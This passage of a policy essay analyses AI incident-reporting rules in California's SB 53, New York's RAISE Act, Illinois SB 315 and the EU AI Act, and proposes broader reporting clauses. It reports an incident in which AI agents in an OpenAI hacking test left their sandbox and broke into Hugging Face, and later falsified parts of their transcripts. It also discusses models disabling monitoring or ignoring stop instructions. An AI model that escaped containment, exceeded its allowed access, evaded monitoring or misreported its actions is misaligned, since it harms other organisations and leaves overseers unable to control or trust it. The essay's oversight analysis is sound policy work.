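Three of the four require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it as an incident until somebody was hurt. By then, investigators might find it very hard to connect the injury to the theft.

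The law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but only if they qualify as critical safety incidents. This excludes some near misses. If a model escapes and is about to cause an injury but has deceived nobody, the event does not yet meet the definition.

Earlier drafts covered more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, lists theft of model weights as reportable whether or not anyone was hurt. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property, and deception was reportable without proof that it materially increased catastrophic risk. The same draft set the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. During the summer, legislators halved the number of casualties that developers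 had to foresee and added a requirement that casualties occur before developers had to report an incident.

Public descriptions of the bill did not always reflect the change. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying*, issued after the bill passed, listed weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control among the reportable incidents without mentioning that someone had to be hurt. It accurately described the deception category, which requires a developer to report when a model lies during routine testing about how well its controls work and the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

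### The intrusion that fell outside the law

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of these definitions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

They checked the incident against each of its conditions. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to finish their task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to produce deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since it fell far short of mass casualties. METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of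 their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception but leaves the risk condition in doubt.

News reports made the law sound narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* left out the deception category and stated that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, and a rule can meet it by excluding incidents such as stolen laptops while still covering an AI agent that breaks into another company.

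Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism is that a developer may need to investigate an event to find out whether it involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but the law requires a report only after the developer has answered those questions. If the developer is unsure, the state may never hear about the event. The burden of proof then works as it did on the night before the Challenger launch, when doubt counted in favour of going ahead.

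An incident rule triggered mostly by injuries also undermines the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence about AI risks. It relies on companies to manage the risks and on the government to verify their claims. Such a rule gives officials little to verify those claims with, though the law's other disclosures help. The report concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

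### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law on frontier models, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to report events such as the theft of a model if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text instead requires developers to report California's four kinds of incident, three of which count only if harm has occurred.

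The amended Act also requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This lowers the standard of proof but does not change what counts as an incident. A developer with good grounds to think that someone has been injured must report, but one that is certain a thief has its model does not have to if it has no sign of an injury. Failing to report can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

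Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena note that it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois also requires independent third-party audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. An audit can find a weakness before anyone is hurt, so it partly makes up for the narrow incident rule.

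The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "leads to" require actual harm, though not necessarily to a person, so a near miss does not count. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act also requires them to test those models, reduce serious risks and keep the models secure, whether or not an incident has occurred. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further by including the theft of model weights among the security breaches that companies should report.

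| Rule | What makes the duty apply | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, risk frameworks and assessments | Building or releasing a frontier model | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, incident reports | One of four kinds of incident | Yes for three, no for deception |
| Illinois SB 315, independent audits | Being a large developer of frontier models | No |
| EU AI Act, testing and risk reduction | Providing one of the most capable models | No |
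| EU AI Act, incident reports | A "serious incident" | Yes, but not necessarily to a person |
| Company frameworks | A model reaches a stated capability | No |

### Triggers based on capability

The leading developers' safety frameworks do not require observed casualties as proof of risk. They list dangerous abilities and the protections the company will add if a model has them. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because of its test results, without waiting for someone to use them in an attack. These frameworks are the closest thing yet to a public, advance statement of what evidence would change a developer's behaviour.

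The main weakness of AI companies' safety frameworks is that each company writes its own and can rewrite it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without persuading anyone that the change is justified, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

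While a framework is in force, however, large developers must comply with it. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its commitments, and the law applies even if nobody has been injured.

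Under California's November recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and it would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the state might also assign auditors to developers. Developers now choose and pay their own auditors. A METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be hired again.

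### One clause, drafted twice

The same recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A faster deadline would achieve little if the definition still required an injury. This is a simplified clause on loss of control with a casualty trigger, close to the one in SB 53:

> A developer must report to the Office any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, within 15 days of discovering it.

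This version has no such trigger:

> A developer must report to the Office any event in which a frontier model, without authorisation, enters a computer system outside its assigned environment, continues to operate after an instruction to stop, or disables monitoring. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the event occurred. This duty applies even if the event harmed no one and even if it began during a test. The developer need not report behaviour that it designed a test to produce, if that behaviour stayed inside the test environment.

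The new clause replaces "loss of control", a term lawyers could argue about for years, with three events that an engineer can look for in computer records. The table compares the new clause with the full incident definitions in SB 53 and the July 2025 draft.

| Event | SB 53 as enacted | July 2025 draft | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped model injures someone | Report | Report | Report |
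| A model breaks into another company and causes a modest financial loss | Only if the deception category applies | Report | Report |
| A model leaves its test environment, and staff stop it before it does any damage | Only if the deception category applies | Only if it deceived its developer | Report |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | No report |
| A model disables monitoring in a sealed test designed to tempt it | No report | No report | No report |

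The row on theft shows that the new clause would not be enough by itself. Legislators could also delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from SB 53's first category.

A broader duty will produce more reports, and many of them will be trivial. Agents may enter the wrong system because of an ordinary configuration error, and a small state office could miss the important case among hundreds of others. Nuclear regulators accept this problem and discard most of the reports they receive. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a short notice first and a full account after it has contained the problem, and could combine minor events in a periodic report. The state could keep the reports confidential and adjust the list of events as it learns which ones matter. They also warn against tying the duty to a developer's own risk assessments without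 setting minimum requirements for those assessments, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

The contents of the report matter as much as the trigger. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was being used internally. That would not have been enough to judge the Hugging Face intrusion. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Developers should add the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its own incidents, so that officials can estimate how often such events happen.
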